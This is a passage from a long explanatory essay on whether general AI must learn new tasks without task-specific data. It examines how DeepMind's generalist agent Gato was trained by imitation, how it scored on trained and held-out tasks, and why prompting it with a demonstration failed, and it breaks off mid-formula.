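# Whether artificial general intelligence must learn new tasks without task-specific training data, and where generalist agents such as Gato fall short

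## Gato and what "learning without training data" means

Gato is a neural network that DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, presented on 12 May 2022. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. Engineers had usually trained a separate set of weights for each game or robot task, but Gato used one set for all its tasks. DeepMind's launch post, *A Generalist Agent* (2022), describes Gato playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. The accompanying research paper, also titled *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022), lists 604 tasks, most of which Gato learned by copying the recorded play of specialist programs. The paper calls such a system a generalist agent. Within two days, people were publicly arguing about whether Gato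 was also a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable and wide-ranging as human intelligence.

The technology journalist Tristan Greene started this debate in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s astounding new ‘Gato’ AI* (2022). He wrote that neither DeepMind nor OpenAI, the company behind the language model GPT-3, had dealt with what he considered the first problem on the way to AGI, building an AI that can learn new things without training. He wrote that Gato was more like a games console that can store 600 games than like one game that a person can play in 600 ways. In a follow-up for The Next Web, he again distinguished Gato from a general intelligence, which he said could learn to do new things "without prior training".

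The console comparison is wrong about how Gato works. A console holds 600 separate programs, and Greene likewise described Gato as a bundle of narrow models, but Reed and colleagues trained a single network. Greene's complaint still holds, because it concerns a 605th task, one that Gato was not trained on. Mike Cook, a researcher Greene quoted, made the same point. He said that people who see one system do so many different things may suppose it could easily learn ten or fifty more, and he thought it could not. A human comparison in O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* supports this point. The writer plays chess and Go but not xiangqi (Chinese chess), and could presumably learn it. If that capacity is what makes a person's intelligence general, then a list of mastered tasks is weak evidence of generality however long it gets, and it is hard to say whether thousands or millions of tasks would be enough.

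Nando de Freitas, a senior author on the Gato paper, replied to Greene on Twitter that "The Game is Over!" and that solving the remaining problems of scale would lead to AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, arguing that AGI would require ideas from the study of human thought, which larger models and more data would not supply.

### One unfamiliar game

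An example makes the terms of this dispute easier to follow. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) made a small platform game and gave it to forty people who had never seen it. A robot figure must cross brick platforms and climb ladders to reach a princess while avoiding fire and an angry pink creature. The players got no manual, weren't told which figure they controlled, and received feedback only when they finished. Suppose a network has to play this game.

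Before it is tested or trained on the game, the network has normally gone through *pretraining*, a long first phase of training on broad data such as other games, text and pictures. If its makers deliberately kept all data from this game out of pretraining, the game is a *held-out task*, and the network's performance on it is some evidence of how well it handles novelty. Reed and colleagues held out four tasks, including the Atari game Boxing. *Transfer* is the effect of the earlier training on learning the new game. It can help, for example if ladders work the same way in the new game as in the earlier ones. If it instead makes the pretrained network do worse than one that starts fresh, researchers call it negative transfer.

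The network can learn to play well in several ways. *Imitation learning* trains it to reproduce a skilled player's recorded button presses in each situation. In *reinforcement learning*, the network presses buttons without a skilled player to copy and receives a reward when it does well (in this game, only when it reaches the princess). Training then makes the choices that led to the reward more likely. *Fine-tuning* means training a pretrained network's weights further on data from this one game.

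Unlike these methods, which all change the weights, *in-context learning* leaves them unchanged. The network plays better because its current input contains some information about the game, such as a few recorded rounds or its own moves so far. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, gave the now usual names to different amounts of help: *zero-shot* for an instruction with no example, *one-shot* for one example, and *few-shot* for several. The GPT-3 team thought one-shot, or sometimes even zero-shot, was the fairest comparison with people, because people often receive a new task in about that form.

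It is unclear how much of in-context learning is learning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as an efficient way to activate knowledge that the model gained in pretraining. In a passage that *The Prompt Report* (2024) reproduces, the GPT-3 team wrote that their terms left open whether a model learns a new task on the spot or recognises a pattern from its training. In the platform game, a model might learn during play that fire kills, or it might already know this from the many other games in its training. A good score on a game with ordinary fire would not show which had happened.

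### Four readings of the objection

Greene's wording shifted between different demands. In May he wrote "without training" and "without prior training". On 2 June, in Undark's *The Long Uncertain Road to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he wrote that AGI would not need "giant troves of data" to learn a task and could manage with a tiny database. He also wrote there that it would learn new tasks "without human aid" and should be able to obtain its own data. His example was a robot that learns tennis as people do, by swinging a racket and getting a feel for the game. Such a robot collects a good deal of data about tennis, so he can hardly have meant that a general intelligence uses no data from the new task.

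At least four things could be meant, and it helps to give each a name.

| Reading | What the system must do without | What would count as passing, in the platform game |
|---|---|---|
| Blank start | Earlier training of any kind | A network with random initial weights learns to finish the game |
| Unseen task | Data from this game before the system first meets it | A network whose pretraining contained no recording, code or walkthrough of this game learns to finish it |
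| Little data | More than a small amount of play or demonstration from this game | The system finishes after about as much play as a person needs, some 3,000 button presses |
| No engineer | People who adapt the system to this game | The system gets from the first screen to the princess although nobody records demonstrations, retrains it or rewrites its software for this game |

A system "first meets" a game when it sees a demonstration or plays it, whichever comes first. If a network trains on ten recorded rounds of a game, the unseen-task test applies only to what its training contained before those rounds.

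### Why a blank start cannot be the requirement

Any learner has to go beyond its data. The fire killed the figure once, so it will presumably kill it again, but nothing in the record of past play forces that conclusion. A family of results from the 1990s, the no-free-lunch theorems, makes the difficulty exact. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain them with breakfast. Someone gets a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings and tries to predict, from the earlier mornings alone, whether today's will be tasty. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. There are seven possible records to predict from (the empty one, two of length one and four of length two), hence 2⁷ = 128 possible prediction rules. Take any one of these rules. It predicts perfectly in exactly one history and is wrong every morning in exactly one other. It errs once in three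 of the histories, and twice in the remaining three. If all eight histories are equally likely, its expected error rate is

(1 × 0 + 3 × ⅓ + 3 × ⅔ + 1 × 1) / 8 = ½,

which is what a coin would achieve. The rule "expect the same as yesterday" does no better than "expect the opposite of yesterday". The general result, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, state it, is that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen cases over all possible problems with two answers.

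So a learner can beat the coin only if it favours some histories over others before it sees the data, and only if the world happens to match that preference. The preference is called the learner's *prior*, or inductive bias. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses the condition as an inner product between two vectors, each with one entry for every function the learner might have to find. Roughly, performance depends on how well the learner's assumptions match the functions that occur in the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that no learner that works from data alone can be universal.

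The theorems do not rule out a generalist agent, although some people take them to prove that every problem needs its own specially designed learner. They give equal weight to all possible data, and nearly all possible data are patternless noise, from which nothing could learn. Goldblum and colleagues point out that real-world data are mostly compressible, meaning that a short program can reproduce them, and that neural networks are biased towards the same kind of simple pattern. When they applied networks designed for images to tables on subjects such as airline delays, the networks still found usable structure. GPT-style models favoured simple number sequences even with random weights, before any training. A general learner can therefore use one broad bias for many tasks, but it still relies on a bias.

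Strictly, the theorems require assumptions, which can come from a designer as well as from earlier training. Even a network with random weights has some. Dubey and colleagues ran a reinforcement learning agent with no previous training on the platform game, and it finished after about 4 million button presses. An algorithm from 2017 could therefore pass the blank-start test, taken literally. The human players finished in just under a minute, with about 3,000 presses, but they fail the test because they all had earlier experience to draw on. The test cannot be what distinguishes general intelligence, since this agent passes it and every adult human fails it.

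The experiment mainly tested how much people rely on what they already know. When Dubey and colleagues redrew the same small game with unfamiliar textures, a new group of forty players took about twice as long (two minutes and 6,500 presses), while the agent needed roughly as many presses as before. The researchers then built a larger game, with a key to fetch and a door to open, and gave each altered version to a new group of 120 people. The ordinary version took 1.8 minutes on average, and the version with plain coloured blocks in place of the recognisable objects and ladders took 4.3 minutes. Only 42 of the 120 players given the blocks reached the key before the door, although nearly everyone had done so when the key was recognisable. Players took even longer, 6.1 minutes, when the pictures were misleading, with spikes and an enemy that looked like ice cream and coins and a ladder that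 looked like fire.

In a further version, players couldn't tell from the screen what the objects were, where they were, which ones they could stand on, or which were alike. They took 20 minutes and died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 deaths in the original, and moved almost at random. Many gave up, even though gravity and the arrow keys still worked as usual and the researchers had more than doubled the pay. If the people who gave up were the ones who struggled most, the game was even harder than the 20-minute average suggests. People and machines alike learn a new game quickly largely by using what they have already learned.

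### Why the other three tests come apart

Greene's objection still has three serious versions if we drop the requirement that a system start blank. A system can meet the standard set by any one version while failing another.

The agent that needed 4 million presses had no data from the platform game before its first attempt, so it passes the unseen-task test. It fails the little-data test because it needed more than a thousand times as many presses as the human players. A language model whose pretraining text included one written walkthrough of the game might do the reverse, reaching the princess after a handful of moves even though the game was not new to it. It would look like a remarkably quick learner to anyone who measured only how much play it needed, and they would have to examine its training data to find the walkthrough.

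How much human help a system needs is separate from whether the task is new and how much data the system gets. Suppose someone fine-tunes a pretrained network on ten recorded rounds of a game that its pretraining left out. The game is new and the data are few, but a person still chose the game, produced the recordings, ran the training and judged when to stop. Reed and colleagues adapted Gato to its held-out tasks this way, using demonstrations. A network that had the platform game among its training games needs no engineer when the game comes up, but it had all the data in advance. Greene had this second case in mind with his console.

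The no-engineer test is also the hardest of the three to apply, because help comes in degrees. Dubey and colleagues showed their agent nothing about how to play, but they did choose its algorithm to suit the game. Standard algorithms were too slow for a game that gives a reward only at the end, so they picked a curiosity-driven one designed for games with rare rewards. A few-shot prompt raises the same doubt, since the weights stay fixed but a person has to find and write out the examples. A strict version of the test would fix the algorithm, the prompt and all the surrounding software before anyone involved knows which game will be used.

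The word "unseen" is similarly loose. The two versions of the small platform game differ only in their textures. A network trained on one would have no data from the other, so the other would strictly count as a new task under the definition, even though the network had already met the same layout and goal. Success there would deserve much less credit than success in a game with different rules, so a result on a held-out task means little unless we know how different the task is from those in training.

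## How Gato learned its 604 tasks

The specialist programs that Gato copied were mostly reinforcement learning agents, each trained in one environment or a small group of them.

### The specialists

For Atari, the specialists used Muesli, an algorithm that Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues introduced in *Muesli* (2021). A Muesli agent starts with random weights and learns by playing. It learns to predict the reward that each button press will bring, and also how much reward will follow after that. Adding the two gives an estimated value for pressing button a in situation s:

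q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · v(s, a)

Here r is the predicted immediate reward, v is the predicted value of the next situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training makes the agent more likely to press a button when its value is above the agent's average for that situation, and less likely when it is below. A cap limits how much one estimate can shift these probabilities, because a single bad estimate could otherwise ruin a strategy that had worked. After 200 million frames per game, the median score across 57 Atari games was 1,041% of a human player's.

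To make Gato's data, Reed and colleagues trained a separate Muesli agent on each Atari game for 200 million steps. If each step is one frame, that is about 39 days of continuous play per game at the console's 60 frames per second. They recorded about 20,000 episodes (complete games) at random points in the agent's training. All the trial and error behind Gato's Atari skills happened at this stage. Gato did not play the games or receive rewards during its own training.

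An agent that is still learning often plays badly, and an imitator will copy bad play as well as good. Where the team filtered the recordings, they kept only episodes whose return (the total reward in the episode) was at least 80% of the expert return. They defined the expert return as the agent's best average over a long run of consecutive episodes, up to 1,000, so that one lucky game could not determine it. The final dataset has about 63,400 episodes for the 51 main Atari games, or about 1,240 per game, so most of the recorded play seems to have been left out.

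The survey *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes the data left after filtering as exclusively near-optimal experience. The filter mattered because Gato's input contains no rewards, so nothing in a recording of a poor game would have marked it as poor.

Some of the demonstrations came from unusual sources. In BabyAI, a grid world where a figure follows written instructions, they came from a scripted bot that used information an ordinary player does not have. DeepMind Lab is a collection of first-person 3D tasks, many of them mazes. The team trained one agent on 18 of these tasks using another reinforcement learning algorithm, IMPALA, then ran it without further training on all 255 levels they wanted to record. Gato trained on 254 of them. The text and image captions came from people, mostly through the web.

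### One sequence for everything

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are usually pieces of words. To train one on Atari games and robot arms, Reed and colleagues had to turn everything into tokens:

- They split text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000.
- They cut images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and put these in reading order, from the top left to the bottom right.
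- Button presses were already whole numbers and needed little change.
- For continuous quantities, such as joint torques (the turning forces at a robot's joints), they squeezed the values into the range from −1 to 1, divided that range into 1,024 equal bins and used the bin numbers as tokens.

A recorded episode then becomes one long sequence, with the first observation followed by a separator, the specialist's action, the next observation and so on. For example, a game picture of 64 by 80 pixels makes 4 × 5 = 20 patches, so one moment of play takes 22 tokens: 20 for the picture, one for the separator and one for the action.

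The network has about 1.2 billion weights, arranged in 24 layers. At each position in the line it produces a probability for every possible next token, based on the tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

L(θ) = − Σ_b Σ_l m(b, l) · log p_θ(s_l | s_1, …, s_{l−1})

The symbol θ stands for the weights, b runs over the sequences in a training batch, and l runs over the positions in each sequence. The actual token at position l is s_l. That token adds about 0.11 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the network gave it only 0.1. The mask m(b, l) equals 1 if the token is text or an action that the specialist took, and 0 otherwise.

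In the example above, the mask is 1 for only one of the 22 tokens, the button press. The picture helps the network predict the button, but a failure to predict the picture adds nothing to the loss. For games and robots, this makes Gato's training plain imitation learning. The loss goes up when Gato gives a low probability to the button the specialist pressed, even if another button would have been better.

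The mask is also relevant to an argument that began when the paper appeared. In *a generalist agent new deepmind publication*, a 2022 thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that Gato could only mimic, because it could not simulate what would happen if it tried different actions. Another asked why a network with so much practice at predicting the next step would not have learned to do this. The mask is evidence for the first commenter's view, since it meant Gato had no direct training in predicting the next screen. It doesn't settle the matter, because a network might still learn to anticipate consequences if that helped it guess the specialist's next action. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024), which describes an open follow-up less than a sixth of Gato's size, reports that training the network to predict observations as well as actions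 helped.

### What the 604 tasks were

Gato acts in an environment in 596 of the tasks, which are called control tasks. Their recordings contain 63 million episodes and about 1.5 trillion tokens. The other eight "tasks" are vision and language datasets, including captioned photographs, questions about pictures, and a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code.

The figure of 604 counts datasets and environment settings, so it is not a very good measure of variety. The collection of web pages, books and code counts as one task, while DeepMind Lab counts as 254, although 237 of its levels use nearly the same map. The DeepMind Control Suite, a set of about thirty exercises in which a simulated body must balance, walk or swim, appears in four versions that together make up 110 tasks. One version gives Gato joint measurements, another gives it camera images, and the other two randomly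 alter the physics, such as the stiffness of the joints. A stricter count would still leave a wide range, since Atari games, grid worlds and robot arms have little in common.

Reed and colleagues sampled some datasets more heavily than their size would dictate. The 51 Atari games held less than a thousandth of the control data but made up 9.5% of the training mix, and control data as a whole made up about 85%. Training ran for a million steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 520 billion tokens. By these figures, Gato went over its Atari recordings about forty times.

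Training Gato took about four days on 256 of Google's TPU chips, which a commenter in *a generalist agent new deepmind publication* priced at about $49,000 at public cloud rates. The estimate leaves out the specialists' training, without which Gato would have had almost nothing to copy. Another commenter was optimistic about this approach, arguing that anyone who can build specialised agents for hundreds of tasks can now merge them into a single network fairly easily. That seems right, but it also means that adding a 605th task this way requires someone to first obtain examples of that task being done well. The web has plenty of such examples for language, but Reed and colleagues acknowledge that no dataset on that scale existed for control tasks.

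### How Gato knows which task it faces

Many of Gato's tasks look alike at the start. Meta-World, a set of tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm, includes both opening a drawer and closing one. The arm, input format and available movements are the same in both tasks. Gato therefore needs information that identifies the task, whereas a specialist trained only to open drawers does not.

The team identified tasks for Gato with prompts, an idea borrowed from language models, instead of giving every task an identification number. They began a quarter of the training sequences with a piece of another episode in which the same specialist did the same task. Half of these pieces came from the end of the episode, where the goal is often visible (an open drawer, for instance), and the other half from random points in it. When they tested Gato on control tasks, they gave it part of a successful demonstration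 by default.

After the prompt, Gato runs in a loop, which Reed and colleagues also describe in their launch post. The environment sends an observation, and the software turns it into tokens and adds them to the sequence. Gato then produces an action one token at a time. The software translates those tokens into a button press or a set of torques, and the environment responds with a new observation.

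On a trained task, the demonstration probably serves more to identify the task than to teach Gato how to do it, since Gato has already been trained on many recordings of an arm opening that drawer. Hu and colleagues identify the need for expert prompts as a difference between Gato and another multi-game agent from the same year. A demonstration of a trained task is easy to find because the specialist has already produced thousands, but somebody would have to produce one for a new task.

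### Scores on the trained tasks

Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each task they scored, averaged the returns and converted them into an expert score:

expert score = 100% × (Gato's return − random return) / (specialist's return − random return)

If random play earns 200 points in a game and the specialist earns 10,200, an average of 3,200 gives Gato an expert score of 30%.

Gato's developers reported that it exceeded 50% of the expert score on over 450 of the 604 tasks. That total is too large for this comparison because it includes eight vision and language datasets with no specialist to compare with, which leaves at most 596 tasks. An appendix gives average scores for twelve groups of environments, totalling 542 tasks, and leaves out the randomised Control Suite versions, the real robot and one other environment. Gato therefore exceeded 50% of the expert score on at least 75% of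 the control tasks if the total is 596, or 83% if it is 542.

The averages in that appendix vary widely. Gato reached about 93% of expert score in BabyAI and 91% in DeepMind Lab, but only 31% on the main Atari games. In the Control Suite it averaged about 64% with joint measurements as input and 26% with camera images.

DeepMind Lab has a large effect on the headline number. One commenter in *a generalist agent new deepmind publication* read the results as near-expert performance on more than 200 of its levels, which would be over a third of all the control tasks. The "expert" on these levels was the IMPALA agent, which had trained on only 18 tasks and had never seen most of the levels where it set the standard. Gato's score of 91% means it copied this agent well, but both could still have played poorly compared with a person or an agent trained on each level.

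On Atari, Gato looks stronger when compared with humans than with the expert agent it imitated, Muesli. Gato matched or beat the average human score on 23 of the 51 games and more than doubled it on 11, but averaged 31% of the expert score. Both results are possible because Muesli can score far higher than people on many of these games. If Muesli scores ten times as much as a human, Gato needs only about a tenth of Muesli's score to match the human.

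Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same size on the 51 Atari games alone. It beat the average human on 44 of them. The Muesli agents that supplied its training data had beaten the average human on the same 44 games and scored below the human average on the other seven.

A network trained by imitation can improve on its teacher a little, for instance by leaving out the teacher's occasional mistakes, and the 80% filter helps by removing bad games. But this kind of training doesn't make the network search for a strategy that none of its teachers found.

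The difference between 44 games and 23 is also evidence that Gato's breadth made it worse at Atari. Both networks had the same number of weights and learned from the same Atari specialists, but Gato also had to fit hundreds of other tasks into its weights. "A Generalist Agent" presents the gap as a sign that a larger Gato might do better. This is plausible, though the comparison doesn't isolate size as the cause. Over a training run of equal length, a network trained only on these Atari games gets about ten times as much practice on them as Gato did, which could explain some of the gap.

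### What the scaling curve measures

Gato was small for its time. GPT-3, from two years earlier, had 175 billion weights, well over a hundred times as many. Reed and colleagues kept Gato small so that it could control a real robot arm without delay, which left open how much better a larger version might be.

"A Generalist Agent" compared networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights, the largest being Gato itself. It tracked each network's expert score on the control tasks during training, averaging first within each group of environments and then across the groups, so that DeepMind Lab's 254 levels together counted only as much as the single puzzle game Sokoban. After the same number of training tokens, the larger networks scored higher.

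Performance improved consistently with network size, which supports the prediction that a still larger network would copy its specialists more closely, though only three sizes were tested. The score has a natural limit near 100%, where the network plays as well as the specialists. Going further would require better specialists or a different kind of training.

De Freitas's claim that only problems of scale remained went far beyond this result. The training data included recordings of every task behind the scaling curve, so the curve measures how well networks of different sizes learn from those recordings. It cannot show whether a larger network would do better at a game it had never seen, which Reed and colleagues examined separately with their four held-out tasks.

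## How Gato did on tasks left out of its training

Reed and colleagues held out four tasks, each from a collection whose other tasks Gato trained on. In cartpole swing-up, from the Control Suite, a cart must slide from side to side until the pole hanging from it swings upright, and then keep it there. In Meta-World's assembly task, a simulated arm picks up a part with a hole in it and fits it over a peg. The DeepMind Lab task is to collect green apples before gold ones. In Atari Boxing, two boxers score points by landing punches.

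The team asked whether Gato could "solve a completely new task efficiently". *Gato's Generalisation*, a critical post on the Alignment Forum, lists this phrase among those that seemed to oversell the paper's results. The complaint is reasonable. The Control Suite has other tasks with the same cart and pole, so Gato had probably already learned how they move. It had also trained with the Meta-World arm on dozens of other tasks. Boxing was the least like the training tasks, because Atari games differ from one another much more than tabletop tasks do.

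### Four starting points

The experiment was designed to find out which earlier training helps with a new task. That meant training several networks from the beginning, so Reed and colleagues used the 364-million-weight version of Gato to save computing power. They compared four starting points:

- a network pretrained on all of Gato's data except the held-out tasks
- a network pretrained only on the collection that the new task came from
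- a network pretrained only on text and captioned images, with no control data
- a network with random weights and no pretraining.

They then fine-tuned each network on demonstrations of the new task. For every task they kept the 2,000 best recorded episodes and drew sets from them ranging from 1,000 episodes down to one. They repeated the draw three times, because results from a set of one or three episodes can depend on which episodes are drawn.

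| Held-out task | What the network receives | Best starting point | Effect of pretraining on text and images alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | Measurements | All data, followed by same collection | None |
| Meta-World assembly | Measurements | All data, narrowly ahead of same collection | Harmful |
| DeepMind Lab apples | Pictures | Same collection and all data about equal | Helpful |
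| Atari Boxing | Pictures | No pretraining | Harmful |

The cartpole and assembly results are the best evidence that Gato's broad training helped it learn new tasks. The network that had also trained on Atari, mazes and text learned these two tasks better than the one trained only on the collection each task came from. The advantage in assembly was small, but it appeared with every number of demonstrations. In the apple task, pretraining on DeepMind Lab alone brought the network close to the maximum reward of 19, which left little room for other data to help.

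Pretraining on text and captioned images did not help with cartpole and made assembly worse, a case of negative transfer, but it did help with the DeepMind Lab apple task. Reed and colleagues suggested that DeepMind Lab's 3D scenes look fairly natural, so a network that has learned to interpret photographs has a head start. *Gato's Generalisation* finds this plausible and proposes testing it directly by removing only the image data from pretraining and seeing whether the benefit disappears. The post also suggests a less interesting explanation, that random weights may be a poor starting point and almost any training might move them into a range from which further training is faster. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same pretraining harmed assembly.

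In Boxing, the network that started with random weights did better than all three pretrained networks. Even pretraining on dozens of other Atari games, the closest experience available, made performance worse.

*Gato's Generalisation* concludes that fine-tuning is fast when pretraining included close relatives of the new task and slow when it didn't, and that unrelated pretraining can make results worse. This fits most of the results, although the apple task shows that data from quite different sources sometimes helps. The post also recommends testing more than four held-out tasks and more than one Atari game. Because Boxing was the only Atari game held out, it is unclear whether its result was typical.

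The team's scoring method slightly inflates the results for all four networks. They tested each network every 100 training steps by letting it play ten episodes, averaged five consecutive tests, and reported the highest average, which favours lucky stretches. The comparison between starting points should still hold, because all four networks were scored the same way. But the method also used a good deal of play in the new environment to find the best version of each network, and that play isn't included in the number of demonstrations.

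### New block shapes and a new stacking order

The robot results look much better for Gato. In this benchmark, a robot arm with a gripper has to put an oddly shaped red block on a blue one, with a green one also present. Gato's pretraining data contained about 387,000 successful attempts in simulation and about 15,000 recordings from a real arm. Each attempt lasts 20 seconds, so the real recordings alone come to more than 80 hours. The pretraining data did not include the block shapes that the team later used for testing.

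Without fine-tuning, Gato stacked the unseen shapes on the real arm in about 50% of attempts. An earlier network trained by imitation specifically for this benchmark had reached 49%. Reed and colleagues then fine-tuned Gato on demonstrations with the new shapes. Ten episodes, just over three minutes of stacking, were enough to match the agent that had supplied the demonstrations. With 100 or 1,000 episodes Gato did better than that agent, and with 5,000 its performance fell slightly.

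In simulation, the full network needed fewer episodes to adapt than the two smaller versions. The smallest was clearly the worst, and the middle one got worse after fine-tuning on a single episode, apparently because it fitted that episode too closely. De Freitas claims that scale is what remains. These results are better evidence for that than the curve for trained tasks, because they measure how well networks adapt.

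The stacking benchmark still tests a familiar task with new objects. The evidence that broader training data helps is also weaker than the evidence that a larger network helps. When the team compared starting points for the 364-million-weight network on this benchmark, the one pretrained only on stacking data adapted best overall, ahead of the one pretrained on everything.

In a further experiment, the arm had to put the blue block on the green one, although all of the stacking data in pretraining showed red on blue. A person steered the arm with a 3D mouse to record 500 demonstrations, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. After fine-tuning on these, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts on the real robot. A network trained from random weights to imitate the same demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%.

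The untrained network's failures help explain the large gap. It usually moved towards the blue block and occasionally lifted it onto the green one, but it almost never left a stable stack. It had learned roughly what to do but lacked the fine control that Gato already had from hundreds of thousands of other stacks. Gato mostly had to learn which block goes where. A person who could already stack red on blue would need one sentence to learn this, whereas Gato needed 500 demonstrations and still failed 40% of the time. The team also added simulated demonstrations of the new task, about a tenth of the fine-tuning data, because they improved the result. The 2 hours and 45 minutes therefore leave out some of the data Gato received about stacking blue on green.

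### Why a demonstration in the prompt was not enough

Reed and colleagues would have preferred to adapt Gato by in-context learning, giving it only a demonstration of the new task in its prompt. In early trials in new environments, Gato did not do significantly better with the demonstration than without it. The team attributed this to the length of Gato's context, which limits the network to considering 1,024 tokens at once.

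The robot arm shows how little that is. At every timestep Gato receives two camera pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. Cut into patches of 16 by 16, each picture makes 8 × 8 = 64 tokens, so the pictures take up 128. The arm's own measurements, the separator and the action bring the total to about 157, judging by the size of the stacking dataset. The context can therefore hold

1,024 / 157 ≈ 6.5 timesteps.

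The arm acts 20 times a second, and at that rate Gato's context window holds about a third of a second. A complete 20-second demonstration has 400 timesteps and takes up about 63,000 tokens, more than sixty times what fits. Gato's own attempt has to fit in the same window, and it pushes the demonstration out as it goes on.

Other tasks take fewer tokens per timestep. An Atari game takes 22, so about 46 timesteps fit in Gato's context window. Cartpole takes only about seven (five measurements, the separator and the action), so about 146 of an episode's 1,000 timesteps fit.

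This shortage matters much less when a network plays a game it already knows. *Gato's Generalisation* points out that DQN, an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari games one at a time, chose its actions using only the last four frames. But a network learning a game from a demonstration may need to use a moment from much earlier.

A longer context would not necessarily have solved the problem. Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2024), in *LMAct*, tested eight language models of the time, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, on six simple tasks. They used up to 512 demonstration episodes and contexts of up to a million tokens, about a thousand times as long as Gato's. For two of the tasks they took the demonstrations from Gato's own training data:

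- In the Atari game Phoenix, most models improved slightly with one demonstration and not at all with more, and none of them beat random play. They tended to repeat the same action, and in Phoenix holding down the fire button releases only one shot.
- In a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, one or two demonstrations helped most models, but further ones made them worse. The best model reached about half of the expert's score.

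In a small grid world, however, Gemini models improved steadily as they saw more demonstrations, at least when the position was given as coordinates. In a control test, Ruoss and colleagues started the models in the same episode they had just been shown, and all but one copied it well. Most of the models could evidently find the right actions in a long context, but they often failed to apply them from a new starting position. The models dated from late 2024 and had not been specially trained to imitate in this way. Ruoss and colleagues thought such training might well help.

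Gato was trained with demonstrations in its context, but these always came from tasks it was also being trained on, so it may have learned only to recognise the task from them. *Gato's Generalisation* speculates that the network's early layers identify the task from cues in the input, and that the later layers handle different tasks more or less separately. The post suggests checking how easily a simple classifier could identify the task from those early layers. If this speculation is right, Gato would have no stored routine to use when prompted with an unfamiliar task.

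### Fixed weights

Gato's weights do not change while it acts. In the LessWrong thread about the paper, one commenter listed this as a limitation, along with the fact that Gato produces no training data of its own. Another replied that a model with fixed weights can still learn at run time, as models like GPT-3 already did from their context, and that Gato's training on varied collections such as Meta-World ought to encourage this. The first commenter answered that Gato's context is short, so anything it learned would soon drop out of it.

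The reply is right in principle, and a later experiment supports it. In *REGENT*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024) built an agent that works around the short context by choosing what to put in it. At each step, the agent searches a few demonstrations of the new task for the 19 situations most similar to the current one, and takes those situations and the demonstrator's actions in them as input. Its weights stay fixed. It performed well on held-out Meta-World tasks and on some held-out Atari games, with fewer than an eighth as many weights as Gato. JAT, the open follow-up to Gato, failed at most of the same tasks even after fine-tuning on the demonstrations.

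However, most of this success seems to come from copying. Sridhar and colleagues also tried a program that uses no neural network to choose actions. It finds the single most similar situation in the demonstrations and repeats what the demonstrator did there. This program also beat the fine-tuned JAT. The full agent blends such copying into its own decisions, and when the researchers removed this blending, it did no better on new tasks than an agent acting at random. An agent with fixed weights can cope with a new task if someone demonstrates it, but this may involve less learning than the score suggests.

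The LessWrong post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* makes a stronger objection. A learner that keeps improving over a long period changes itself as it goes. According to the post, a network trained to imitate such a learner cannot reproduce those changes using only its activations, the temporary values it computes from its current input. A commenter describes a possible middle position, in which a network can learn in context what is close to its existing knowledge, needs more evidence for what is further away, and cannot form some ideas at all. The commenter suggests that developers could then train what the network learned in context back into its weights.

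The success of *REGENT* doesn't answer this objection, because its agent handles one task at a time and doesn't accumulate what it learns. But the objection concerns long-run learning, and Gato failed at something much smaller, which was learning a single new task from its prompt. Gato's short context and the way it trained with prompts are more likely causes of that failure than its fixed weights.

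### The trouble with Boxing

Reed and colleagues suspected that pretraining didn't help with Boxing because its images look so different from the rest of the data. They also cited earlier research which found that Atari games differ sharply in controls and strategy as well as appearance. These differences would explain why pretraining didn't help, but it is less clear why it made performance worse. A network that had learned only irrelevant things might be expected to do about as well as an untrained one.

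An agent can overcome the unusual look of Atari games. Sridhar and colleagues converted game screens into numbers with a network trained only on ordinary photographs, and their agent could still use demonstrations of unfamiliar games such as Pong. It needed about 10,000 recorded steps, which is few for Atari. Every method they tried failed on two of their five held-out games, Space Invaders and Stargunner. Those games last about ten times as long as Pong, so their length may explain the failures better than their look does.

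JAT struggled on several held-out Atari games and on held-out Meta-World tasks, which makes it less likely that Boxing was simply a bad choice of test. But JAT is much smaller than Gato and has a different design, so its poor result in Meta-World doesn't cancel Gato's good one. The evidence on Boxing supports, at most, the conclusion that Gato's pretraining produced little that carries over between Atari games. Another generalist agent might still do better.

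### Imitation without trial and error

Gato's other limit is that it cannot improve through its own attempts, because it learned without rewards and so gets no signal to repeat what worked. In the platform game, it could walk into the fire forty times without becoming any less likely to do it again, unless a person recorded better play and trained it further.

Imitation also becomes unreliable away from the demonstrations. One small error puts the imitator in a situation that the expert never got into, where it has no example to follow and is likely to make another error. A theorem by Sridhar and colleagues gives an idea of how quickly this can undo an imitator. Suppose an episode has H steps and each step earns at most one point. Their agent then falls short of the demonstrator by at most

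min{H, H²(1 − e^(−λd))}

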